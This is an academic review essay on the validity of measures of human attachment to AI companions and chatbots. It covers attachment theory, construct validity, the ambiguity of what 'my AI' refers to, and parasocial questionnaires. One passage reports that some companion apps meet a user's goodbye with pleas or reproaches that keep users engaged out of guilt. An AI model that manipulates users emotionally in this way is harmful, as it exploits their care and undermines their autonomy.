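# Measuring human attachment to conversational AI: are the instruments valid?

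## What attachment is and what makes a measure of it valid

In psychology, attachment is a lasting emotional bond to someone or something in particular, which a person seeks out for closeness and comfort and is distressed to lose. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed the idea to explain infants' bonds with their caregivers. Later researchers applied it to lovers, friends and pets, and in recent years to conversational AI, meaning programs that hold open-ended conversations in ordinary language. Some of these are general assistants, such as ChatGPT, and others are "companion" apps, such as Replika, built for ongoing emotional relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports 28 million active users for the companion service Character.AI and 2.5 million for Replika, and cites a survey in which 72% of 1,060 American teenagers had tried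 an AI companion at least once.

It is harder to establish whether any of these users are attached to the program than to count them. Researchers mostly rely on questionnaires, often borrowed from studies of romantic partners, pets or television personalities. Another method is brain imaging, which largely uses photographs of a loved person. A high score on a borrowed questionnaire might indicate a bond with an AI, or that someone finds the program useful. Telling these apart is a problem of validity, which psychologists have long debated.

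### The attachment system and its four markers

Bowlby proposed that natural selection equipped infants with a behavioural system that keeps them near a protector. Fraley and Shaver (2000), in *Adult Romantic Attachment*, describe it as a control system, much like a thermostat. The child monitors whether the caregiver is nearby and responsive, and plays and explores as long as that is so. When ill, frightened or separated from the caregiver, the child searches, cries and clings until they are close again. Mary Ainsworth, the psychologist who did most to ground the theory in observation, watched infants with their mothers at home through the first year and then in a laboratory.

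Ainsworth's *Attachments Beyond Infancy* (1989) set out the definition of attachment on which most later work depends. An affectional bond is a fairly long-lasting tie to a partner who matters as a unique individual and is "interchangeable with none other". The person wants to stay close, takes pleasure in reunion, suffers from unexplained separation and would grieve at permanent loss. An attachment is an affectional bond in which the person also looks to the partner for security and comfort. A mother's bond with her baby is an affectional bond but not an attachment, because she gives care and does not normally look to the child for her own security.

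In *Romantic Love Conceptualized as an Attachment Process*, Hazan and Shaver (1987) extended the account of infant attachment to adult couples. They argued that the same biological system underlies both bonds, and that adults feel safer when their partner is near and responsive, as infants do with a caregiver. Love also involves sex and caregiving, which they treated as separate systems closely linked to attachment.

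This work has produced four markers of attachment: proximity, separation distress, a safe haven and a secure base. A sister who rings every evening with nothing particular to report is staying close, or keeping proximity. A husband who sleeps badly and keeps checking his phone while his wife is abroad is showing separation distress. A safe haven is the person someone calls first after a frightening diagnosis. A secure base is harder to see because its effects appear elsewhere, as when a teenager takes a place at a school overseas and manages well there, partly because she knows her father will pick up the phone. Fraley and Shaver count three functions because they include separation distress under proximity. They regard a relationship that serves all three as the best candidate for a true attachment.

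De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four markers, but some of his evidence fits the definitions loosely. For proximity, he cites ratings of how close users felt to the app and interviews with 14 Replika users who talked with it daily, some of whom kept it open while they worked. People also keep programs such as calendars open at work without being attached to them. For the safe haven, he relies heavily on studies in which a conversation relieved loneliness. These are evidence that the program can comfort people, but only indirect evidence that people seek it out when upset. He concedes that the secure-base claim has the weakest support.

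Attachment theory does not rule out attachment to a machine. Ainsworth held in 1989 that a bond belongs to the individual and not to the pair, so the theory allows for a one-sided bond. Her earlier theoretical review, *Object Relations, Dependency, and Attachment* (1969), described dogs and monkeys that became attached to inanimate surrogates, and children who turn to a cuddly toy when tired or ill because their natural attachment figure is not there. Whether anyone is attached to a chatbot is therefore an empirical question, and the answer depends on the measurements.

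### Bond, strength and style

People often use the word "attachment" for three separate facts about a person: whether a bond exists, how strong it is, and how the person tends to behave in bonds generally.

Researchers who study infants seldom need to check that an attachment exists. Ainsworth (1979), in *Infant—Mother Attachment*, called the infant's tie to a caregiver part of the "ground plan" of the species, which fails only when a baby has too little contact with any one caregiver. Studies of adults do need that check, but Fraley and Shaver complain that researchers rarely make it and commonly assume an attachment once a couple has been together for some arbitrary length of time. In 1991, Cindy Hazan and colleagues had tested for attachment by asking people whom they stay near (proximity), whom they turn to when upset (safe haven) and who gives them a base (secure base). Children mostly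 named parents, while adolescents and adults mostly named friends or partners. The results suggest that these functions move to a new figure in sequence, with proximity first, the safe haven next and the secure base last, and that a full romantic attachment takes about two years to form on average. Nobody knows whether that timetable holds for chatbots. If it does, many studies of new chatbot users will have measured them before an attachment could have fully formed.

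The strength of an attachment is harder to measure, because the result depends on which marker the researcher counts. Securely attached people are more likely to name their partner as a safe haven and secure base, so a count of those functions makes them look the most attached. Anxious people suffer more after separations and breakups, so a measure of distress ranks them highest. Fraley and Shaver wanted indicators that do not confuse the bond with the security or insecurity of the person who has it, and in 2000 they wrote of finding them as work still to be done. Ainsworth had argued in 1969 that a child who clings during an illness has not become more attached, and that a phobic wife who cannot let her husband out of sight does not necessarily love him more than a calmer wife loves hers. She concluded that no set of indices then existed for the strength of an attachment, since anxiety,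 ambivalence and stress affect every behaviour one might count. A total score from a chatbot questionnaire has the same problem when it is read as "more attached" or "less attached", apart from any difficulties specific to AI.

Attachment style is a person's general way of behaving in bonds. Hazan and Shaver first measured it by asking people which of three short self-descriptions (secure, avoidant or anxious-ambivalent) fitted their romantic history. Later work replaced the types with two dimensions, anxiety (fear of rejection) and avoidance (discomfort with closeness). People have an attachment style even if they have never used a chatbot, so a finding that anxious people use companion apps more would be evidence about who uses the apps, but not about whether any of those people have a bond with the app.

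### Things that look like attachment

Several ordinary states can produce the same questionnaire answers as attachment, most obviously liking. Ainsworth reports that Bowlby distinguished playmates from attachment figures by when a child seeks each one out. A contented child may prefer the playmate, but a frightened child goes to the attachment figure. By that test, enjoying a chatbot's conversation on a good day is weak evidence of attachment compared with turning to it on a bad day.

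Habit also produces regular contact. A person who opens an app at eight each morning may feel restless when the server is down, but the time of day and the morning coffee prompt the behaviour, and another app would probably do. Trust is an expectation that a person or thing will perform as it should. Most people trust their bank but would still switch to another for a better rate.

Dependence overlaps with attachment in everyday speech and in many questionnaire items. Here it means reliance on AI that is hard to reduce. Ainsworth (1969) distinguished the two in her account of dependency in small children. A dependent person seeks help or approval, and it makes little difference who provides it, whereas attachment is to a specific individual and survives that individual's absence. A programmer who can no longer work without a coding assistant, but would switch to a rival product tomorrow,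 is dependent and unattached. Someone can also be attached without being dependent, for example if they chat with one companion for ten minutes a week and would grieve to lose it.

The parasocial concepts come from research on mass media. A parasocial interaction is the feeling, during exposure, of being in an exchange with a media figure who cannot know you, as when a viewer answers a newsreader's "good evening". A parasocial relationship is a lasting one-sided bond that continues between exposures. De Freitas counts some of these bonds as attachments, but many probably are not, because a viewer can follow a presenter fondly for years and never think of her when in trouble. Chatbots also fit the definition awkwardly because, unlike newsreaders, they reply to what the user has just said.

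De Freitas adds caregiving to the list of constructs close to attachment. Some companion apps respond to a goodbye with pleas or reproaches, and a user who stays out of guilt may be looking after the character without drawing any security from it. Ainsworth made the same distinction between a mother's bond with her baby and the baby's attachment to her. De Freitas recommends that researchers measure caregiving and attachment separately.

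### Why a reliable score can be about the wrong thing

In psychology, a construct is the quality that a measure is meant to capture. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined it as a "postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Attachment, anxiety and intelligence are all constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which scores reflect the intended construct and not something else.

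Reliability is a different property, and a much easier one to demonstrate. It is the consistency of scores, whether from one occasion to another or from one item to the next. For consistency between items, researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, named after the same Lee Cronbach. When all items have similar variances it comes out close to

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r),

where *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between pairs of them. Ten items with an average correlation of .5 give an alpha of .91, which most journals would accept as excellent. Twenty items with an average correlation of only .2 still reach .83. The formula contains nothing about what the items have in common.

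Suppose a researcher writes a ten-item scale of attachment to a chatbot, with items such as "I count on it for advice", "It is there when I need it", "I turn to it when I have a problem" and "I would find it hard to manage without it". An accountant who uses the chatbot to look up tax rules agrees with all of these. Her colleague, who prefers the printed manual, disagrees with all of them. Across a few hundred such people, answers to the items are strongly correlated, so Cronbach's alpha is high, and since working habits change slowly, the scores will be much the same next month. Usefulness alone has produced these consistent scores, and the accountant might not notice if someone replaced her chatbot overnight with an equally good one.

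Cronbach and Meehl warned that "high internal consistency may lower validity", and the example suggests how. A researcher who wants a higher alpha drops the items that correlate weakly with the rest. In this scale, those are likely to be the items about grief or about missing one particular persona (the character the user meets, with its name, manner and remembered history), because few people agree with them and agreement has little to do with tax rules. Dropping them makes the scale more reliable but a worse measure of attachment.

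### Evidence about what a score means

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), named two ways a test can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out part of the construct, as when a scale has six items on comfort and none on loss. Construct-irrelevant variance means something other than the construct raises or lowers the scores, as usefulness does in the accountant's case. The same scale can have both faults. Judges who know attachment theory can check items against the four markers, but they cannot tell whether "I turn to it when I have a problem" will make respondents think of a breakup or a spreadsheet error. The researcher has to find that out from the respondents, for instance by having them think aloud as they answer.

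Factor analysis is a statistical method that groups items by how strongly the answers to them go together. It is exploratory when the researcher is looking for groups and confirmatory when the researcher is testing a grouping proposed beforehand. If theory distinguishes a safe haven from a secure base, the corresponding items might be expected to form related but separate groups. The researcher names the groups, called factors, and the names can be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl imagined an investigator who finds that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities all share one large factor, and who concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Then a block-design test, with instructions given in mime, turns out to load heavily on the same factor, and the investigator has to reconsider that conclusion. A factor labelled "attachment to AI" could be misnamed in the same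 way.

Comparing a measure with other measures is a harder check on its validity. Convergent evidence shows that it agrees with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence shows that it differs from measures of other constructs. Cronbach and Meehl described an invented test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test could be measuring anxiety or academic ambition. Correlations of .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale favour anxiety. Negligible correlations with social class and vocational aims count against ambition, and this evidence matters as much as the evidence for anxiety.

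They also showed how to put rough limits on validity. For example, a test might be meant to measure creativity, defined as independent of knowledge. If it correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, then .40 squared, or 16%, of its reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If it also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative lower bound for the share that reflects creativity is 36%, so the true share lies between 36% and 84%. By the same arithmetic, if a chatbot attachment scale correlated .80 with perceived usefulness, 64% of its reliable variance would be irrelevant, leaving at most 36% for attachment. This calculation assumes that attachment and usefulness are independent, but they may not be, since people become attached more easily to a figure who helps them. Before seeing the data, a researcher should decide on theoretical grounds how much overlap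 to allow.

Convergent evidence for the accountant's scale would be easy to collect and nearly worthless. Its scores would correlate with hours of use, with intention to keep using the product, and with any other "attachment" scale that contains items about relying on the chatbot. Discriminant evidence, from comparing the scale with a plain measure of usefulness, would quickly expose the problem.

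Measurement invariance means that items work the same way across groups of people or across targets (whatever an item is about, such as a spouse or a chatbot). In the usual statistical model, a person's answer to an item equals an intercept, plus a loading multiplied by the person's level on the construct, plus error. The loading is how steeply answers rise as the construct rises, and the intercept is the answer expected from someone whose level is zero. To compare two targets, researchers check in stages whether the same items group together for both, whether the loadings match, and whether the intercepts match. A difference in average scores reflects a difference in the construct only if all three hold.

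The item "I count on it for advice", reworded with "him" or "her" for a spouse, would probably have different intercepts for chatbots and spouses. Suppose answers run from 1 to 7 and each unit of attachment adds one point for either target. People with no attachment to a spouse might answer 2 on average, because they have little reason to seek that person's advice. People with no attachment to a chatbot might answer 5, because it is designed to give advice. A user with no attachment to the chatbot would then get the same score as someone with three units of attachment to a husband, and a study that compared such averages would report that people are as attached to their chatbots as to their spouses. Passing every stage of invariance testing still wouldn't show that a scale measures attachment, because a scale that measured usefulness equally well for both targets would also pass.

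### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of interlocking laws that connect it to other constructs and, directly or indirectly, to things people can observe. Researchers validate a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking whether they come true. For attachment to an AI, the predictions might be that high scorers seek out a particular persona more when upset than when bored, and that they mind if an equally capable one replaces it. Cronbach and Meehl insisted that the network be public, because people who hold different networks will draw opposite conclusions from the same results. If one researcher defines attachment as feeling close and another requires distress at loss, a scale that predicts only closeness is valid for the first and invalid for the second. When a prediction fails, the investigator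 may blame the test or revise the theory, for example by deciding that bonds with AI lack separation distress. Cronbach and Meehl accepted this freedom as normal in science, but held that nobody can keep claiming a test reflects a construct when the results are repeatedly negative.

Messick kept this framework but argued that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of scores, not to the test itself. Scores depend on the respondents and the setting as well as on the items. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, added that validity is a matter of degree and changes as findings accumulate. A researcher who replaces "partner" with "chatbot" in a well-studied scale of romantic attachment therefore cannot carry over the old evidence, because the interpretation is new. Messick also counted social consequences as evidence. If a regulator restricted companion apps for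 teenagers because of high "attachment" scores, and the scores had really recorded homework help, the harm would come from invalid measurement. He also thought that the name of a construct carries a value judgment, so it matters when one team calls a set of answers "attachment" and another calls a similar set "dependence."

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected much of this. They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. In *Validity and Truth*, they wrote that a test is valid for an attribute exactly when the statement that its scores measure that attribute is true. On this view, correlations with other measures are no longer central to validity, because two things can correlate for many reasons. Validation research should instead trace how the attribute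 affects the score.

The causal account is the most demanding of the three for anyone studying AI. If nobody in a sample of office workers has a bond with the chatbot, their scores on the accountant's scale will still vary, perhaps widely, but differences in attachment cannot be the cause. On this account, the scale does not measure attachment in that sample, however good its alpha. Ainsworth's 1969 position is consistent with this, since she located attachment in an inner structure that shapes behaviour. But she also granted that one can infer the structure only from behaviour. The obvious objection to Borsboom and colleagues is therefore that, in practice, the case that an attribute exists rests on much the same observations that Cronbach and Meehl would collect.

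The accounts differ less over which studies to run than over which results should settle whether a measure is valid. The causal account has a practical advantage with chatbots, because a chatbot's usefulness so easily produces the correlations a researcher hopes to find. That account gives researchers a reason to change the bond while holding usefulness constant, or the reverse, and see whether the answers change. It also requires them to specify what the bond is with. In "I count on it for advice", "it" could refer to a named persona, a version of the underlying model, the app or AI in general, and an AI has no fixed form that would settle which one the respondent meant.

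## Which thing a person is attached to when the AI has no fixed form

The question "How close do you feel to your AI?" could be about any of at least eight things. This ambiguity doesn't arise when a researcher asks a woman how close she feels to her husband, because both of them know whom the question is about. Ainsworth's definition of attachment requires one irreplaceable partner, but it doesn't specify how to choose among the eight.

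### The candidates

The underlying model is the trained network that produces the text, although people who mention it usually mean a product line such as Claude or GPT. A model version is one release in that line with its own weights (the numbers it learned in training), so GPT-4o and GPT-5 are separate networks with the same maker and similar names. A single conversation is one exchange with its own transcript, and a popular version runs a great many at once.

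The persona depends on a record of its past with the user, which the app or the user keeps. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who saved a statement the companion had written about himself, in case the companion ever needed reminding of it. The picture or voice is a separate possible object of attachment, since a user can often change it without changing the character.

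The app is the program the user opens, and it may pass every message to a model that another firm owns. The company that runs the app sets the rules and can close the service. People mean AI in general when they say they would rather confide in AI than in another person.

### One companion, two models

Suppose Ines has talked for a year with Rowan, a companion she set up inside a general assistant. She dislikes a recent update, so she exports the chats, has Rowan write a summary of his character and their year together, and loads the summary into a companion app that runs on a different firm's model.

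| Candidate | In March | In April |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Firm A's | Firm B's |
| Model version | A's latest release | B's latest release |
| Conversation | The last of several hundred | A new one |
| Persona with memory | Rowan, with a year of chats | Rowan's description and a summary of the year |
| Picture or voice | A portrait and A's synthetic voice | The same portrait, another voice |
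| App | General assistant | Companion app |
| Company | Firm A | The companion app's maker |
| AI in general | Unchanged | Unchanged |

In March, Ines's phrase "my AI" refers to all of these together, so nobody needs to ask which one she means. By April, five have been replaced, two have partly survived, and one is unchanged.

Suppose she rates "I feel close to my AI" on a scale from 1 to 7. Neither a falling score nor a steady one would show whether she is attached to Rowan. If her answer drops from 6 in March to 3 in April, her bond with Rowan may have weakened. Or the bond may be as strong as ever, and she is rating a chatbot that has Rowan's name but feels like a stranger to her, while she misses the original. If she answers 6 both times, either her bond with Rowan survived the move or she never had one and would feel as close to any agreeable chatbot.

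Her old account may also still be open, with the first Rowan in it. "My AI" could then refer to either of two characters who share a name and a past.

### What philosophers think a user is talking to

David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads", not to abstract models or hardware. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasons. A model in the strict sense is a mathematical function that does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across contexts that no single character fits it. Hardware does not fit either, because a service may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and one processor handles many people's conversations. A thread is a series of stretches of processing, each continuing the conversation from the last,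 and it can continue when the service switches models partway through.

Beckmann and Butlin think that a switch of models does break the chain. As a model works through a text, it stores intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word) and uses them to produce later tokens. By their count, Llama 3 70B uses 64,000 of these links to earlier positions for a single prediction at the 101st token. Some of the stored results resemble plans. When researchers asked Claude to rhyme with a line about grabbing a carrot, a representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude began the second line. A different model that took over two words into that line could not use the stored results. It would have to reread the transcript and form its own plan, and it might well end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation involves two minds in succession,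 if any. They also propose two views that draw the boundary of a mind around a persona, but both tie the persona to one particular model.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues partly against Jonathan Birch, who thinks that too little connects one step of computation with the next for anyone to persist through a conversation. He calls the character a "persisting interlocutor illusion". The paper rejects that conclusion and holds that a character has a mind, and stays psychologically continuous, if attributing mental states to it gives accurate and manageable predictions of its behaviour. This can be true even when several models produce the behaviour.

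These views differ on whether Rowan survived the move. On Chalmers's account, he could survive it if the new model took up the old transcript, though it is unclear whether a summary would be enough. On all three views that Beckmann and Butlin favour, Ines has a new interlocutor. If Birch is right, no lasting Rowan existed even in March. Asking the program does not help either. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community, quotes a user to whom GPT-5 had said it was "not the same being" as the earlier companion, but a model's statements about itself depend heavily on its prompting and training.

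The philosophers are asking where a mind might be, but Ines could be attached to something that has no mind, so their answers don't determine what she is attached to. Their disagreement matters for measurement because it leaves researchers with no agreed fact about what "my AI" must refer to. *The Artificial Self* holds that the boundary of an AI's identity can be drawn coherently in many ways, including around the instance, the model or the persona.

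### What users treat as irreplaceable

Interviews and public posts mostly suggest that people are attached to the persona. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that users commonly distinguished their companion from the model and the platform. Some thought of the model as a medium through which the companion reached them, and complained that generic-sounding replies were "out-of-character". Some of the 14 users interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) described a long attachment to one character across several platforms or formats.

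More detailed evidence comes from China, where new rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026 and several providers restricted or withdrew characters that users had created. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, analysed 89 posts about this on the social platform RedNote, with 3,430 comments and replies, which they paraphrased to protect the writers. Many users had rebuilt their companions elsewhere. One felt that the companion had returned once the character, the model and the shared memories were all in place. Another got the same loving words without the warmth, and a third found that the companion referred to events that had never happened between them. A user who had spent nearly three years with one companion thought that a copy with the same memories and character would not be the same companion. Others kept the original account in case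 access came back, and treated the rebuilt version as temporary. Because the study covers only people who cared enough to post, it shows the range of judgments but not how common each one is.

Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, proposes a theory of how people judge whether an AI is still the same one after a change. The theory is untested, and Ru wrote it mainly with robots in mind. In this theory, a user comes to know a particular AI by how it looks and sounds, how it usually behaves and their shared history. After a change, the user weighs what has survived, and some of it counts more than the rest. If this is right, two people with equally strong bonds could go through the same update and disagree about whether their companion still exists.

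One of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed described their companion as the base Claude model itself rather than a persona. The survey might have missed others like that. Lee and colleagues kept 43 of 502 responses, and many of those they removed as spam gave "ChatGPT", "Grok" or "Gemini" as the companion's name. After examining these responses further, they decided that the respondents were not in relationships with the models, which may well be correct. But screening responses this way means assuming that a genuine bond is with a named persona.

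In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people in romantic or intimate relationships with AI. Fourteen of them listed more than one main platform. For five, the researchers recorded "multiple" instead of the partner's name, meaning there was no single AI. They still classed one of those five, who had 22 months' experience with AI, under "Deep Attachment".

### The argument from an ambiguous target

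The difficulty can be put as a short argument:

1. Attachment is a bond with a particular other.
2. A measure of attachment must identify that other.
3. A chatbot offers several candidates, and they can come apart.
4. So a score from a measure with no stated target is ambiguous.

Under Ainsworth's definition, a person is attached to a particular other. This part of the definition is worth keeping because it separates attachment from dependence. Lakhan (2026) makes the same distinction for AI in *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*.

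Even with a soft toy, it can be unclear which "particular" thing a person is attached to. In *Deco*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine adults who had each kept an emotionally significant object for at least six months. Five valued the exact object and its history. One, the owner of a plush aubergine, would have accepted another of the same form. The other three valued their object for a story or person behind it, such as the friend who had given one of them a keychain. All nine would probably have agreed that they were attached to "it". By Ainsworth's definition, the aubergine's owner either has no attachment or is attached to a type of object, which the definition does not obviously allow.

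A measure doesn't have to identify the other itself, but the researcher and the respondent need to have the same one in mind. Questionnaires about marriage can say only "my partner" because both would pick out the same person, next year as well as today. That agreement can come from the wording, a follow-up question or a setting in which only one candidate is present. A firm that uses a score only to predict who will renew a subscription can do so without knowing what its customers are attached to. A researcher who interprets the score as attachment does need to know, because on the causal account of validity that Borsboom and colleagues defend, it matters what causes the answers, and a bond with Rowan and a fondness for an app are different causes even if they produce the same answer.

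There is good evidence that the candidates can be separated, and not only for people who move their companions. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studied AI agents that kept their conversation history but, because of a software quirk, stopped receiving their persona instructions when a session resumed. Some went on chatting appropriately while identifying themselves as the underlying software. After the conversation had apparently recovered, only 1 of 18 still spoke as the persona, compared with all 17 that had kept their instructions. A user who did not ask the agent who it was might never have noticed. Many people, however, use one app with its default character and pay no attention to new versions. The candidates have never separated for them, and they may have no view about which one matters. A single survey of such people can leave the target of attachment unstated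 with little harm, unless someone wants to predict what they would grieve for.

The score is ambiguous, which is a weaker criticism than calling it invalid. A high scorer may well be attached to a persona. But if one person's 6 reflects attachment to a persona and another's reflects attachment to a product, their average does not describe the strength of either bond. Using the companion's name in each item would narrow what respondents could be rating, although in Ines's case "Rowan" names a character in both apps.

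### Whether the four markers can settle it

De Freitas compares objects, celebrities, pets, humans and AI companions on seven features that he expects to strengthen attachment or caregiving: whether the target responds, seems to understand, is always available, seems to have an inner life, validates, refrains from judging and elicits care. In his comparison, only AI companions have all seven. Humans, for example, are not always available, and pets do not validate. Because he also finds all four markers of attachment among users, he calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects".

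His comparison omits whether the target is one identifiable individual, which irreplaceability depends on. A spouse, a dog, a celebrity and a particular teddy bear are each clearly one individual, but it is doubtful whether an AI companion is.

Researchers who look for the markers one at a time face the same problem, because each marker may have a different target. Imagine a man who stays close to a chat app all day (proximity), turns to whichever AI is nearest when he is upset (safe haven), and would grieve only for a character called June (separation distress). None of these relationships serves all the functions that Fraley and Shaver look for. Finding each marker somewhere among users of AI companions therefore does not show that any one user has a full attachment bond.

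The closeness ratings that De Freitas cites are also hard to interpret. Replika users reported feeling closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships. The difference could come from the products, from the people who choose them, or from one group rating a character and the other a tool.

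Lakhan accepts that seeking contact or comfort and being distressed at separation may be attachment functions of these bonds, but adds that the functions a user perceives do not establish that the system has feelings, is aware or intends to care. This is not evidence against the user's attachment, because attachment theory allows for one-sided bonds.

### Replies to the argument

A man may come back from a war or a brain injury with a different temper, and his wife can remain attached to him while saying that he is not the man she married. Similarly, we shouldn't conclude that every model update ends a bond. But the wife is always referring to one living man, whereas an old version of a persona can keep running unchanged alongside a new one. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) allows that two systems may have the same "functional self" and still be separate candidates for moral concern.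 A user with two copies of a companion may be attached to one of them, to both, or to the character they share.

People also form strong bonds with God, groups and fictional characters, none of which has a single visible form. A believer who prays to God and a reader who loves Sherlock Holmes can both say whom they mean, so a questionnaire can use the name. Groups are closer to the chatbot case. A football club can replace its players, manager and owner over twenty years without its supporters doubting that it is the same club. But when Wimbledon FC moved to Milton Keynes in 2003, many supporters had already founded AFC Wimbledon, which they regarded as the real continuation of the club. A survey of "attachment to Wimbledon" that year would have had to specify which club it meant. Researchers can therefore measure bonds with such targets, but they have to specify the target when the name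 could refer to more than one thing.

The best reply is that a persona may be stable enough to be the thing a user is attached to. Many users talk as though it is, and some users in the RedNote study recognised their companion after a move. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* proposes prediction as the test of continuity, and a well-documented character could pass that test on several models.

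Personas are also easy to disturb. In the Reddit community that *My Boyfriend is AI* analysed, members reported in 22% of the discussions about models that a companion's personality had drifted even though the version had not changed. In a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model had come to present itself as conscious and altered only the stored results from its own earlier turns, not the transcript. They asked "who are you?" ten times in each condition. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original results and a "language model" every time with the altered ones. The character depended partly on stored results that no user can see and that another model could not have used.

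The most reasonable default is still to assume that people with a named companion are attached to the persona and its memory, because that is what most of them describe. A study that makes this assumption should ask participants whether they would accept the same character running on another model, and whether they would accept a new character if the model stayed the same.

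## Questionnaires made for media figures

Television personalities have one face, one name and a regular programme, so a viewer who is fond of "the woman on the six o'clock news" leaves little doubt about whom she means. Researchers could therefore write questions about these figures without the difficulties that a persona like Rowan creates. In *The Oxford Handbook of Parasocial Experiences* (Forster, 2023), Jayson Dibble and colleagues review 21 questionnaires on parasocial bonds and conclude that several measure something other than what their names suggest, a problem that arose with television before anyone tried the questions on chatbot users.

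### The original scales

Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl introduced the idea of parasocial interaction in 1956 to describe a technique in which a presenter looks into the camera, greets the audience and pauses. The viewer answers, aloud or inwardly, and the presenter guesses the answer and carries on as though he had heard it. If both play their parts well, the viewer experiences a conversation. Horton and Wohl called it a "simulacrum of conversational give-and-take" because the presenter cannot see or hear the viewer. Under their definition, the viewer feels that an exchange is taking place when none is. Researchers only had to measure the feeling, since no viewer of a broadcast was in a real exchange with the presenter.

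Alan Rubin, Elizabeth Perse and Robert Powell published the Parasocial Interaction Scale in 1985. People rate 20 statements about local television newsreaders from 1 to 5, such as "I think my favorite newscaster is like an old friend" and "I sometimes make remarks to my favorite newscaster during the newscast". The researchers tested the scale on evening-class students at two campuses in Illinois. Cronbach's alpha was .93, and a single factor explained 46% of the variance in the answers. With 20 items, an alpha of .93 requires an average correlation between items of only about .40. Uli Gleich later argued that the scale contains several distinct factors, and many researchers have used only some of the items. Researchers have also applied the scale to soap-opera characters, politicians and social media celebrities, in countries from Belgium to China.

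Tilo Hartmann and Charlotte Goldhoorn returned to Horton and Wohl's original idea in 2011 with the Experience of Parasocial Interaction scale. People watch a clip, then rate six endings to the sentence "While watching the clip, I had the feeling that [name] ...". The endings include "was aware of me", "knew I was there" and "reacted to what I said or did". The first sample was 198 Dutch people aged 15 to 78, and alpha was .87. Later studies have usually found a single factor.

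This scale has the best experimental support of the adult measures. In one study, researchers filmed a single performance of a health message from two angles at once. Some participants saw the speaker facing the camera and others saw her from the side, so the two versions differed only in how directly she seemed to address them. Several experiments have found that direct address raises scores on the scale. Dibble and colleagues pooled nine results from seven papers on direct address, not all of which used this scale, and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations on parasocial interaction. This is close to the evidence that the causal account of validity requires, because researchers changed what should produce the experience and the scores changed as well. But most of the experiments changed gaze, posture and wording together, so they don't show which produced the effect.

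Rebecca Tukachinsky's 2011 questionnaire distinguishes two kinds of parasocial relationship, with one scale for friendship and another for love. Each scale has two factors. The friendship factors are communication ("Sometimes, I wish I could ask X for advice") and support ("I would be able to count on X in times of need"). The love factors are emotional ("X influences my mood") and physical ("X is very sexy looking"). Alphas ranged from .84 to .92. People scored higher on friendship for figures they thought of as friends and higher on love for figures they had a crush on, as they should if the scales work.

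Tukachinsky's samples were small, with 90 students in the first study and 64 in the second. *Measuring Machine Companionship* (Banks, 2025) follows a rule of thumb of at least ten respondents per item, which would mean 240 respondents for Tukachinsky's 24 items. But later studies found the same two factors of love in other samples, so the early result was probably not a fluke.

### A scale with the wrong name

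Dibble, Hartmann and Sarah Rosaen compared these measures in 2016. The Parasocial Interaction Scale correlated .44 in its full version and .54 in its short version with Hartmann and Goldhoorn's scale, the one it should have agreed with best if it measured interaction. Its correlations with Tukachinsky's two friendship factors were higher, from .71 to .75. The full version also correlated .50 with a measure of closeness, compared with .30 for Hartmann and Goldhoorn's scale. Dibble and colleagues concluded that the most popular measure of parasocial interaction measures parasocial relationships instead.

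Hartmann co-wrote the rival scale, so he was not a neutral judge, but the wording of the older scale supports the conclusion. Few of its 20 items describe a feeling of exchange while the news is on. Most are about liking the newsreader, looking forward to the programme or wanting to know more. The handbook calls the scale's name a "misnomer" but still recommends four to six of the items as a measure of friendly parasocial relationships.

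Researchers can easily repeat this mistake with AI. A study might report that a chatbot produces strong "parasocial interaction" when participants have only said the chatbot feels like an old friend. A reader who sees only the label and not the questionnaire items would take this as evidence about what happens during a conversation.

Even under its correct name, Rubin's scale is a poor guide to attachment, because its items largely omit the four markers. One item, about missing the newsreader during a vacation, concerns separation. Another, about being less satisfied with a different newsreader, is close to Ainsworth's requirement that an attachment figure be irreplaceable. Looking forward to tonight's programme might count as proximity. No item covers turning to the newsreader when upset, or coping better with the rest of life because of him. Tukachinsky's support items come closer to measuring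 a safe haven, but they are hypothetical for a television figure, and for fictional characters she introduced them with "If X was a real person".

One questionnaire, the Adolescent Romantic Parasocial Attachments scale, does have "attachments" in its title. Sarah Erickson and Sonya Dal Cin published it in 2018, after asking 376 female college students to recall a celebrity they had liked at ages 12 to 14. Its ten items include "I often daydreamed about [this person]" and wanting to support the celebrity's career. The items describe a teenage crush quite well, but none covers comfort in distress or confidence away from the celebrity. Scores on the scale correlated .74 with Tukachinsky's friendship and love items combined, and the handbook identifies no advantage to the new scale.

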